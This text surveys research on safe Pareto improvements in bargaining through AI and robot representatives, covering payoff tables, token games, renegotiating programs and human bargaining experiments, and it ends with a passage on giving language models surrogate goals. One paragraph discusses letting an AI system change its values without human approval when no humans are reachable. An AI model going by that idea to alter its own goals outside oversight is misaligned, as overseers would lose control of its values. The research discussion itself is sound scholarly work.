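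In one example, two people have AI assistants that arrange a meeting. If both assistants choose slot 1, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If each person is confident that the other will give way, each may submit a program that insists on her own favourite slot, and then they don't meet.

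They could avoid this with programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program and first works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the defaults would choose different slots, and both programs specify slot 3 as the replacement, the assistants meet in slot 3. Otherwise, each program does what its default would have done.

This approach doesn't rely on the isomorphism assumption. The programs calculate directly what would have happened, so the assistants don't have to play a second game in the same way as the first. However, each side has to put its real default into code that the other can read. Aliceland's parliament couldn't do that if its default were the judgement of a human commission.

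### When only one side restricts its representative

The SPIs described so far require both principals to act together. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe unilateral SPIs, in which only one principal changes her representative's options or payoffs. The other principal can tell his representative to play as usual, or play the game himself after seeing her instruction.

The simplest case needs no new payoffs. Greta and Hugo each have a robot, and the two robots share a resource that Hugo's robot manages. Greta's robot can steal from the resource or refrain, and Hugo's can guard it or leave it open. Greta's payoff is listed first.

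| | Hugo's robot guards | Hugo's robot leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Greta's robot steals | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Greta's robot refrains | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for Greta's robot, so Hugo's robot guards the resource, and the payoffs are 1 and 2. If Greta makes her robot unable to steal, Hugo's robot leaves the resource open and each side gets 4. This is an ordinary commitment of the kind Schelling described that happens to benefit both sides.

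In the Complicated Temptation Game, the robots must also choose between two projects. They work better if they choose the same one, but Greta prefers project 2 and Hugo prefers project 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs in a 2021 draft:

| | Guard, project 1 | Guard, project 2 | Open, project 1 | Open, project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal, project 1 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Steal, project 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
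| Refrain, project 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| Refrain, project 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Greta's robot steals, because stealing is again better whatever Hugo's robot does. Hugo's robot therefore guards. The payoffs don't determine the choice of project.

Greta now forbids her robot to steal. Hugo's robot sees this and leaves the resource open, so the robots play in the bottom right corner. But if Greta's robot uses her real payoffs there, it may choose its project differently. By default, it would choose project 1 if it thought Hugo's robot was more than three-quarters likely to choose project 1. In the bottom right corner, the threshold is only two-thirds. This lower threshold could move both robots from project 2 to project 1, and Greta would get 3 instead of the 4 she would have had by default.

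So she also gives her robot new payoffs, copied from the top left corner of the table. In the table below, only her robot's payoffs differ from the real ones.

| | Open, project 1 | Open, project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain, project 1 | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Refrain, project 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

For Greta's robot, this is exactly the game it would have played by default. Hugo's payoffs are all 1 higher than in that game, which doesn't affect his robot's choices. The games are therefore isomorphic, and the robots should choose the same projects as before. The real payoffs are better for both owners in every case:

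| Projects chosen by Greta's and Hugo's robots | By default | After Greta's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Greta was partly lucky here. She can't change Hugo's payoffs, so the method works only because his payoffs in the two corners already match.

### Why not impose a favourite outcome?

If Greta can bind her robot and Hugo can't bind his, she may do better than the SPI by ordering her robot to refrain from stealing and work on project 2. If Hugo's robot then does what is best for him, it leaves the resource open and joins project 2. Greta gets 5 every time, which is the most she could get from the SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this objection and agree that it is often right.

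They reply that Greta can't always count on Hugo to do what is best for him. He would have had 4 by default if the robots had chosen project 1, and now he gets 3. He might guard the resource anyway, which would leave them both with nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In theory the second person should accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often split the money equally.

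Hugo might retaliate because he has an instinct for fairness, committed himself earlier, or wants a reputation for resisting pressure. None of these gives him a reason to resist an SPI. A reputation for accepting SPIs would help him, since it would encourage others to offer them.

Suppose Greta expects the SPI to lead to each shared project half the time, for an average of 4. If Hugo retaliates with probability r, imposing project 2 gives her an average of 5(1 − r), so the risk of retaliation would change her mind only if r is more than 20%. In Huck and Müller's experiment, about 10% of followers punished a leader who had committed. At that rate, she would average about 4.5 by imposing project 2. Punishing would also hurt Hugo more than it hurt those followers, since he would have to give up 3 to take 5 away from Greta.

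The case for the unilateral SPI is stronger if Greta and Hugo will meet again, or if Hugo is sure that the robots would have chosen project 1. If he expected project 2 by default, Greta's order would raise his payoff from 2 to 3, and he would have little to resent. To choose between the SPI and imposing her favourite outcome, Greta therefore has to guess what Hugo thinks would have happened. She doesn't need this guess to compare the SPI with the default.

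## When safe restrictions exist and whether each side would adopt them

In the Demand Game, the parliaments could replace armies with leaders because their commissions would never have sent a leader by default. Restricting options and changing payoffs usually works only if there are unused actions like these. If the commissions might use every action in the game, the parliaments would have to match each action with one from the same full set to keep the same structure, which only shuffles the outcomes. A country's payoffs over the whole table then add up to the same total as before, so one outcome can become better for it only if another becomes worse, which an SPI doesn't allow.

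The exception is a game in which one payoff profile (a payoff for each player) is at least as good for everyone as any possible default outcome. The players can then agree on it. For example, Myerson's two players, who get 50 each if both are friendly, could both promise to be friendly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls this a simple SPI. The SPI in the Demand Game is an isomorphism SPI, and the two standard assumptions about representatives can't establish any other kind.

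### Promises that others can check

The solution to the Demand Game depends on the commissions treating a harmless clash as war, and the other country can't easily check whether they do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* instead studies promises that others can check by watching how the game is played. A court can enforce such a promise, or the player who breaks it can lose her reputation. Nobody has to adopt new payoffs, so the players don't need representatives.

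The simplest such promise is to avoid certain actions. Players can achieve more with a token game, in which they first bind themselves to translate the result of symbolic moves into real actions, then make those moves.

In the paper's example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, and can do so by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better than claiming the whole, whatever the other country does, so by default both claim only the disputed part. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the one that sent its navy gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10.

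If each country expects to get close to 5, they can't agree on a single outcome, because no outcome is worth more than 7 in total. The outcome worth 7, in which both countries claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, never happens by default. It gives 8 to the country that sends its navy and −1 to the other.

So the countries play a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper, and they turn over the slips together. They have already agreed to act on the result as follows, using a public lottery where necessary:

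| Slips | Default payoffs | New average payoffs | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim the whole seaway. The first country sends its navy two-thirds of the time, and the second does so otherwise. |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same, with the countries reversed. |
| Two announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 80% of the time, both claim the whole seaway and a coin toss decides who sends a navy. Otherwise, both announce a claim to the disputed part. |
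| Two navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | A coin toss decides between war over the disputed part and two announcements. |

Each default payoff x becomes 0.6x + 2, so the token game has the same structure as the original, and the countries should play it the same way. (The paper prints −5.5 for two navies, but the rescaling requires −4.)

If both countries write "navy", they still go to war half the time. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could tell their commissions to fear a harmless clash, but these countries play for themselves and would stop fearing a clash unless it actually harmed them.

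The new payoffs are also only averages. A country that writes "announcement" when the other writes "navy" gets −1 two-thirds of the time, instead of the 0 it would have got by default. The players can avoid this risk by letting each result of the token game stand for a single real outcome, but then fewer games have an SPI.

### When a token game can help

The main obstacle is an efficient default outcome. Nobody can gain from changing it unless somebody else loses, so its payoffs must stay the same. Each player's new payoffs must also all follow from the old ones by a single linear rule, such as 0.6x + 2. If the rule leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged. In Chicken, for example, daring while the other driver swerves gives payoffs of 5 and 1, and the reverse gives 1 and 5. Both outcomes are efficient, so the 5 and the 1 must stay the same for both drivers,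 and no ordinary token game can help.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* determines when safe restrictions exist for all two-player games with more than one possible default payoff profile. If no profile is efficient, there is always an SPI. If two or more are efficient, there is no isomorphism SPI. If exactly one is efficient, the answer depends mainly on whether that profile gives the players their highest or lowest default payoffs, because a rule that holds a middle payoff fixed and raises the payoffs above it would lower those below it.

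A computer can find an SPI of this kind quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints. Promises not to use certain actions are harder to work with, because deciding whether any set of them gives an SPI is NP-complete. Even checking one proposed set is as hard as telling whether two networks have the same structure, for which no fast general method is known.

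Comparing games is easier when the principals already have a list of them. The earlier finding that this comparison can be very hard allowed arbitrary assumptions about how the games correspond. But *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* also shows that the comparison is easy under the two standard assumptions. A computer can find every safe improvement that these assumptions imply by chaining, reversing and combining correspondences until no new ones follow.

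The proof relies on max-closedness. An assumption is max-closed if we can rank the outcomes of each game so that, whenever a corresponds to a′ and b to b′, the higher of a and b corresponds to the higher of a′ and b′. Finding an SPI from scratch can still be hard because there are too many games to list.

If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they don't need a token game. They can agree to replace any inefficient outcome with a better one and keep the others unchanged. An SPI then exists whenever some possible default outcome is inefficient. This requires unusual openness, though it might be possible if, for example, everyone knows that a player plans to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper.

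### Burning utility

In a later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended token games in three ways. One is to let players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, for example by burning money. This can help make players better off by keeping the token game matched to the original.

In one game, a default outcome gives the players 4 and 0. The token game raises the first player's payoff to 5 but has to leave the second player's at 0, because an efficient outcome elsewhere in the table fixes all of her payoffs. The players get these payoffs from a real outcome that gives each of them 5, and the second player burns her 5. If she kept it, the token game would no longer match the original, and the players might not play it the same way.

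Burning helps only in a limited way. If a two-player game has no SPI with ordinary token games, burning can't create one that benefits both players.

### Paying each other

Payments between the players help in many more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this with a version of Chicken in which Ida gets 6 instead of 5 if she dares and Max swerves. No action is dominated, so the players have no unused actions to draw on. The last column of this table shows one way to produce the new payoffs.

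| Ida, Max | Default payoffs | New average payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | Ida dares and Max swerves. |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | Ida dares, Max swerves, and she pays him 4. |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 | Ida dares and Max swerves 60% of the time, and both swerve otherwise. She pays him 1.2. |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 | They crash 88% of the time. Otherwise, Ida dares and Max swerves. He pays her 1.2. |

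When the players can pay each other, they can divide a total however they like, so the size of the total matters. The largest total here is 7, when Ida dares and Max swerves. Changing that outcome can't help one player without hurting the other, so Ida's 6 and Max's 1 have to stay. Max's 1 lies between his other payoffs, so all of his payoffs stay the same.

Ida's best payoff is 6, so her other payoffs can move up towards it. When she swerves and Max dares, they get 6 in total but could get 7, so her payoff can rise from 1 to 2. Each of her original payoffs x then becomes 0.8x + 1.2, and no SPI of this kind can give her more. In the equilibrium where both randomize, her average payoff rises from about 2.54 to 3.23, while Max's stays at 2.67.

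Max has no reason to object to this, but no reason to take part either. Ida could offer him a fixed fee, but she would lose the fee whenever she would have got 6 anyway, so the agreement would no longer be safe for her.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the general condition for any number of players. Payments yield an SPI if no possible default outcome reaches the highest total payoff the players could achieve. If some default outcomes do reach that total, there is still an SPI if at least one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is her best or worst by default, and she could also get a different payoff by default. Ida meets this second condition. Neither driver meets it in the original game of Chicken, because every outcome except a crash gives a total of 6, and each driver gets 1, 3 or 5 depending on which outcome it is.

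### Selling a bet on the outcome

Even in the original game of Chicken, the drivers can gain by making payments to a third party. They play a token game in which they never crash. If both write "dare", they both swerve and get 3 each, and then each pays 12 to whoever holds a certain security. This leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. After any other result, they get their usual payoffs and pay nothing.

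The drivers sell the security before they play and split the price. In the equilibrium where both randomize, they would crash once in 36 games, so a buyer who expects this would pay up to 24/36, or 2/3. Each driver then gets an extra 1/3 whatever happens, which raises their average payoff from 8/3 to 3.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe this as the reverse of an insurance contract. The drivers receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. The buyer is making an ordinary bet, so he needs to estimate the chance of a crash, but the drivers don't. If no outsider will take the bet, two separate groups of players can swap securities instead.

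The sale must not affect how the drivers play. They can't make any other commitments first, or they could drive up the price by making a crash more likely. The buyer must have no influence on the game. The drivers also shouldn't learn the price until they have played, because knowing it could change what they expect of each other.

With a willing buyer, this method works in nearly every game whose total payoff can vary. In the case of Nora's van, every sale gives her and the florist $4,000 in total but divides it differently, so payments between them can't produce an SPI. But they could agree to trade even when their prices clash, and sell an outsider a security that pays the $4,000 in that case. If the chance of a clash is one in four, the security is worth $1,000, and each of them gets $500.

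These results assume that players can pay any amount and that every payment arrives in full. A driver who could go bankrupt instead of paying 12 would risk less by daring, so the token game would no longer match the original.

### How often random games have an SPI

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table combines all sizes. The gain is the average increase in the players' total payoff under the best SPI, assuming that every outcome that survives the deletion of dominated actions is equally likely. The average includes games without an SPI.

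| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain | Games with an SPI if mixtures can dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one payoff profile | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.0% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 13.8% |
| Restricting options and changing payoffs | 6.4% | 0.042 | 8.5% |
| The same, with copies of actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| Restricting options and changing payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 18.1% |
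| Token games | 9.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% |
| Token games with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 51.6% |

The last column uses a stronger dominance assumption, under which representatives also ignore any action that does worse than some random mixture of other actions. This usually leaves more actions unused. The stronger assumption increases the number of games with an SPI by between 11% and 54%, depending on the method. The smallest increase is for token games with payments, which often don't need unused actions.

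Token games with payments look far better than the other approaches, but 71% of the SPIs they produce benefit only one player, as with Ida and Max. Both players benefit in about 13% of games, only slightly more than the 12% for restricted options with payments. If a player who gains nothing won't sign, most of the advantage disappears.

Random payoffs are also a poor model of haggling, where many possible agreements are efficient and players disagree about which to choose. The van game is a typical example, and an outside bet is the only one of these methods that helps in that game.

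### Why a side might refuse

Even though an SPI leaves nobody worse off if everyone adopts it, each side may have reasons to refuse. DiGiovanni describes three risks in his research agenda:

- The counterpart joins the SPI but demands more, because a clash now costs less. Insured drivers may take more risks for the same reason.
- The counterpart stays out and demands more from a side that it knows is willing to soften a clash.
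- The counterpart insists on a different SPI.

Oesterheld has raised the separate problem that an SPI may be better than the default without being better than every other instruction a principal could give. In the example from the last section, Greta might have done better by ordering her robot to work on project 2.

### Disagreement about which SPI to use

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the last of DiGiovanni's three risks the SPI selection problem. It resembles the equilibrium selection problem that SPIs were meant to avoid, though less is at stake if neither side would end up worse off than it would have been without an SPI.

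Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their random games to measure how often the players would disagree about which SPI to choose. When restricting options and changing payoffs could benefit both players, they had the same favourite SPI about 97% of the time. With token games and payments, they had the same favourite only 37% of the time.

When the players preferred different SPIs, one could accept the other's choice. A player who did this still got 46% of her largest possible gain on average with restricted options, but only 9% with token games and payments. The Nash bargaining solution would give players 82% of their largest gains with restricted options and 62% with token games and payments. Payments make more SPIs possible, but they also let each player ask for most of the benefit.

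These figures assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to them and to the other player. But that value depends on how each player expects the original game to go, and a player may have reasons to lie about that.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether a player who chooses whichever program looks best to her would choose one that renegotiates. In their example, two people are trying to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing to either.

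Suppose the first person puts a program that insists on slot 1 inside a renegotiation program that proposes slot 3 as the fallback. If the other program proposes the same fallback, she gets a payoff of 1 instead of nothing. If it doesn't, her program still insists on slot 1, as it would have without renegotiation.

She can't lose by doing this, as long as the other program doesn't punish hers for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain it won't. They consider such punishment implausible because a renegotiation program acts just like the original unless both sides agree on an improvement.

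The players still have to propose the same replacement. To make this easier, each program can announce a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs use a fixed rule to choose an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for both players. The players have little reason to argue about the rule, since a player who dislikes it can announce a different set.

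### What renegotiation guarantees

With programs like these, and under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player gets at least her payoff from the efficient outcome she likes least. These minimum payoffs are called the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The worst of these for either person is worth 1 to that person, so each gets at least 1 even if both original programs refuse to compromise.

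DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have no reason to avoid the programs that achieve this. Suppose the first person's program would otherwise fail to arrange a meeting. She adds to its set every outcome worth at least 1 to her and exactly 1 to the other person. He could get 1 by agreeing to slot 1, so none of these outcomes rewards him for holding out. If she also accepted outcomes worth more than 1 to him, he might refuse everything else, and she would lose her chance of getting 3.

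The outcomes she adds must also depend on the other program. Suppose she would otherwise have got a 70% chance of meeting in slot 1, worth 2.1 to her and 0.7 to him. If her program always accepted slot 3, the rule might select that slot instead and leave her with 1. So she adds only outcomes at least as good for both of them as what they would otherwise have got.

Even many rounds of renegotiation between the programs do not guarantee a higher minimum. If each person thinks the other will eventually offer nearly everything, each makes only tiny concessions, so both gain a little in every round but may still finish barely above 1.

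The guarantee is worth less the worse it is to give in. If two countries dispute territory, each is guaranteed to do at least as well as if it had conceded everything. This prevents a war that would be worse for either side than surrender, but they may still fight if both prefer war to surrender.

### Doubts about the assumptions

The guarantee also requires each player to be certain that if her program accepts these additional outcomes, the other program won't accept fewer as punishment. The argument for this assumption is that the other player would gain nothing by being stricter.

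DiGiovanni reports two objections to this reasoning. One is that an agent may avoid using detailed information about its counterpart, for fear of being exploited. It might look only at whether the counterpart uses SPIs, and demand more if it does. The other, from Lukas Finnveden, is that the programs offer the minimum payoffs even to a counterpart that has become more aggressive, so the counterpart has little to lose by demanding more. DiGiovanni thinks the programs should make this offer only if the counterpart hasn't become more aggressive, but he hasn't yet confirmed that the proof works with this change.

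The model also assumes that players submit their programs at the same time. In reality, one side might announce its commitment first to influence the other. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but that this needs more careful checking.

Finally, each side must be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. Otherwise, Aliceland couldn't tell whether Bobbesia had raised its demands because Aliceland was willing to renegotiate.

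### Demands that anticipate an SPI

A side can protect itself by joining an SPI only if the counterpart won't demand more as a result. DiGiovanni gives two versions of this condition and calls both provisional.

An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demand it would have made had the counterpart not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demand it would have made had it known, before choosing its demand, that the counterpart would not take part.

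Suppose an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part in an SPI. If it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out, it would have demanded only 50%. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. The counterpart faces a demand of 60% either way, so it loses nothing by taking part. But the agent demanded 60% because it hoped that an SPI would make any conflict less harmful.

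This can make real conflict more likely. If the agent demands 60% and the counterpart does not take part and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110% and nothing makes the resulting conflict less harmful. If the agent had demanded 50%, the two would have agreed.

When players submit renegotiation programs at the same time, participation independence holds automatically, because neither player can react to the other's choice and each renegotiation program makes the same demands as the original program inside it. But a player who expects renegotiation can still put a more aggressive program inside their renegotiation program, so foreknowledge independence may fail.

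DiGiovanni connects foreknowledge independence with Vojtěch Kovařík's main objection to this line of work, that its framing is unrealistic. The proofs compare an SPI with a default that is already fixed, but a parliament that expects harmless clashes might appoint a more aggressive commission, which would make the default worse than if nobody had thought of SPIs. Oesterheld has a similar worry about someone who plans to let an AI system manage her resources in 20 years. If she knows the system will be protected from the worst threats, she may make many other decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train it.

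One reply is that participation independence may be enough. It already ensures that a counterpart does no worse by joining than by refusing, and in the model with simultaneous programs, it combines with the assumptions about punishment to give each player a reason to join. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the exact argument for it is less clear. He values it mainly because it ensures that adopting an SPI can't backfire against counterparts who refuse to use one.

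Another reply is to adopt the protection before making any demands. A principal can give its representative a surrogate goal, an additional goal that counterparts can threaten instead of what the principal cares about. A representative that has this goal before it starts to bargain could lose something in a clash, so it has no reason to demand more than usual. The principal can demand more at little risk to itself if it sets the demands first and adds the goal later.

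A surrogate goal might also be easier to verify. The counterpart might need to check only that the representative has the new goal and full control of the bargaining, not how it would have acted in other circumstances. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question.

Early decisions can also rule out an SPI that everyone would later want. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have kept the option open by allowing the system to adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it can't reach any humans.

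## Experiments with people and language models

Proofs about commitments and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) assume that players respond to restrictions in particular ways. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on students who bargain for small sums and, more recently, on language models.

### Locking in a minimum share

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play variants of the ultimatum game. In each of 16 rounds, a proposer and a responder who had never met before bargained over €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

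A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer didn't see the lowest offer the responder would accept. In another version, the responder announced a minimum before the proposer made an offer and couldn't lower it afterwards. In the last version, both players announced such minimums at the same time. Announcing a minimum is a form of removal, because the computer would not carry out a deal that gave the player less.

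If players care only about money, the proposer in the ordinary game should keep everything or nearly everything. As in Miettinen and Perea's model, commitment should reverse this. The proposer should not commit, and the responder should demand €10, which leaves the proposer with the €2 he would get without a deal.

No responder committed to a minimum of €10, and most chose €6 or close to it. Proposers in the ordinary game, whose position mirrored that of these responders, demanded more, and their demands grew with experience. When both players could commit, proposers also did so, and by the final rounds nearly all the minimums on both sides were €5 or €6.

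The table shows estimated average payoffs in the last round. They come from a statistical model, so a row can add up to slightly more than €12.

| | Responder | Proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can commit | €3.63 | €5.91 |
| Only the responder can commit | €5.94 | €5.73 |
| Both can commit | €6.05 | €6.12 |

Commitment raised the responder's payoff by more than €2 and had no significant effect on the proposer's. Most of the gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could.

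Agreement became more common with each round, by about 1.3 points when one side could commit and 2.1 points when both could, so someone who bargains only once may not do as well. The players also knew they had €12 to divide, which made half each an obvious split. Nora and the florist don't know each other's limits, so they have no obvious split, and their commitments could clash more often.

A dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't fully explain these results, because it should have restrained proposers in the ordinary game as much as it restrained responders who could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen think the results fit better with reciprocity, in which people are kinder to someone who has left them good options, and with a concern that both players should have similar opportunities. A responder who commits to €10 leaves the proposer with nothing worth choosing, and the proposer may refuse to go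 along.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough that responders would not gain by backing down. But many responders chose a smaller penalty, so they would still do better by accepting an offer below their stated minimum than by rejecting it.

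### Refusing to see a demand

A player can also restrict herself by avoiding information. Poulsen and Roos (2009) studied this in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* with 254 students in Copenhagen, who played 15 rounds. The first player demanded part of 100 points, then the second player made her own demand, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100.

If the second player sees the first player's demand before making her own, he can ask for nearly everything and expect her to take what is left. If she can't see it, they are in effect choosing at the same time, and an even split is the natural guess. In the main version of the experiment, she decided beforehand whether she would see his demand, and he learned what she had decided. Refusing to look is another case of removing an option, because she can no longer fit her demand to his.

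Fewer than 40% of second players refused to look in the early rounds, but more than 85% refused towards the end. In a separate version, the first player didn't learn whether the second player had refused to look. The table shows average demands and payoffs in both versions.

| | His demand | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't look, and he knows | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| She looks, and he knows | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
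| She doesn't look, and he can't tell | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| She looks, and he can't tell | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

When the first player knew about the second player's refusal to look at his demand, her refusal gained her about 15 points without reducing his. Larger demands didn't benefit him because second players often punished them by asking for more than was left, which gave both players nothing. In a version where the second player always saw the demand, 22% of second players did this after a demand for 65 of the 100 points, and 70% did after a demand for 80.

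When the first player couldn't tell whether the second had looked, the second player's refusal to look hurt them both. The first player still asked for about 60, the second asked for about 49, and the demands were usually incompatible. This is good evidence for Schelling's premise that the counterpart has to know about a restriction, but it comes from only about 60 cases because second players in this version refused to look just 18% of the time.

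Players who should look did so from the start, but those who should not look took many rounds to learn to refuse. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier account of the same experiment, suggests that people start with a habit of treating information as good and have to unlearn it. They seem to have learned from past earnings, since the more a player had earned in rounds when she didn't look, the more likely she was to refuse again.

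The experiment made this lesson fairly easy to learn. Players repeated one simple game and saw the result each time. They used the restriction only to get an even split, so the other side had little reason to resent it.

### How intentions affect the response

Restricting a bargainer's options can change how people judge an offer as well as what they can gain by refusing it. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) limited proposers in an ultimatum game to two offers. Responders were more likely to reject an uneven offer if the proposer could have made an even one. The experiment tested the effect of removing options from the proposer. Accepting the uneven offer paid responders the same amount in either case, so a responder who cared only about money would have treated it the same way.

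This effect can help a principal whose representative has limited authority. The customer in the pizza shop pays the full price partly because haggling with the clerk is useless, but he may also find the price less insulting when it comes from someone who can't change it.

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, asked whether people are also lenient towards a proposer who doesn't know what his offer is worth to them. The 592 participants in Cologne each played once. The proposer chose between two offers, one of which always gave him more (€6). A random draw determined whether this offer was good for the responder too or gave her only €1. When it gave her only €1, the other offer gave the two players nearly equal amounts. If she rejected the offer, both got nothing.

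The responder always knew the result of the draw, but the proposer sometimes did not. The proposer knew he could make either offer and lacked only information about the consequences, so this isn't one of the four kinds of missing option. The table shows how many responders accepted the €1 offer, depending on what they knew about the proposer.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted €1 |
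|---|---|
| The experimenters told him the result | 11 of 16 |
| The experimenters didn't tell him | 15 of 16 |
| He chose to find out | 14 of 35 |
| He chose not to find out | 7 of 12 |
| He tried to find out and succeeded | 8 of 20 |
| He either didn't try to find out or tried and failed | 21 of 31 |

Responders were most forgiving when the proposer's ignorance wasn't his fault, and least forgiving when he had gone out of his way to learn that the offer was bad and made it anyway. In another version, responders couldn't tell whether the proposer had found out, and 8 of 16 accepted the offer.

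These groups are small, so some of the differences could easily be due to chance. If deliberate ignorance had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 14 of 35 and 7 of 12 would appear about a third of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the proposer didn't choose to be ignorant, or when the responder can't tell whether he did. Most proposers didn't try to exploit these effects. When they had the choice, about three-quarters tried to find out the result, and most of those who learned that the €6 offer was bad for the responder made the other offer.

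Ignorance can also hurt a negotiator. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite work by Roth and Murnighan in which people made lower offers to partners who didn't know how much money was available. In the Cologne experiment, the informed player could only accept or reject an offer, so she couldn't exploit the other player's ignorance. Roth and Murnighan's informed players made the offers, so they were more like the coffee shop owner who doesn't tell the baker about the road works.

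### Hiring a representative

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, added representatives to the ultimatum game and found that proposers who used one got a larger share. In theory, a proposer doesn't need a representative to commit him, because his offer is already final. Responders may have been more willing to accept a low offer from someone other than the person who profited from it, which would fit the findings about intentions.

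According to Chlaß and Miettinen, hiring a representative helped either side when the other could see the representative's pay contract. Under Katz's conditions, a secret contract should make no difference. But responders with secret contracts got a smaller share than if they had bargained for themselves, because proposers expected their representatives to accept tougher offers.

Like Nora's promise to pay Sam a bonus for a high price, contracts of this kind discourage some options without removing or forbidding them.

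Representatives may also make agreement less likely. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) note that face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but often seems to break down in the real world. They suggest this is because real negotiators usually represent someone else, and they found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained in place of their principals.

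This matters for SPIs, which are safe compared with a default in which representatives already bargain. If two principals would have reached a deal by talking to each other, an SPI doesn't guarantee them an outcome as good as that deal.

### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Many SPIs require a representative to treat a harmless outcome as seriously as a real one. For example, the commissions had to fear a clash between leaders as much as war. A surrogate goal makes a representative treat the threat of a harmless outcome as seriously as a real threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt such a goal.

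In one scenario, ScamCo, a fraudulent company, wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses. Suppose David's representative cares as much about stopping ScamCo from burning that money as about stopping the rumours. ScamCo can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting paid. If the representative refuses and ScamCo carries out this threat, the restaurant is unharmed.

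The surrogate goal changes how the representative evaluates the outcomes, without removing any of its options. The representative has to give in to threats of burning money about as often as it would have given in to threats of spreading rumours. If it gives in less often, ScamCo has a reason to go back to threatening to spread rumours. If it gives in more often, David pays more often than he would have by default.

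Even if David's representative responds to both threats in exactly the same way, ScamCo is only indifferent between them, so it might still choose rumours. David could give it a reason to switch by making his representative slightly less willing to give in to real threats. But if ScamCo didn't understand the surrogate goal and threatened rumours anyway, it would face a more stubborn representative than before. Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the version with equal responses, partly because they expected that version to be harder to implement.

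They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a threat of burning money as it would have answered the corresponding real threat.
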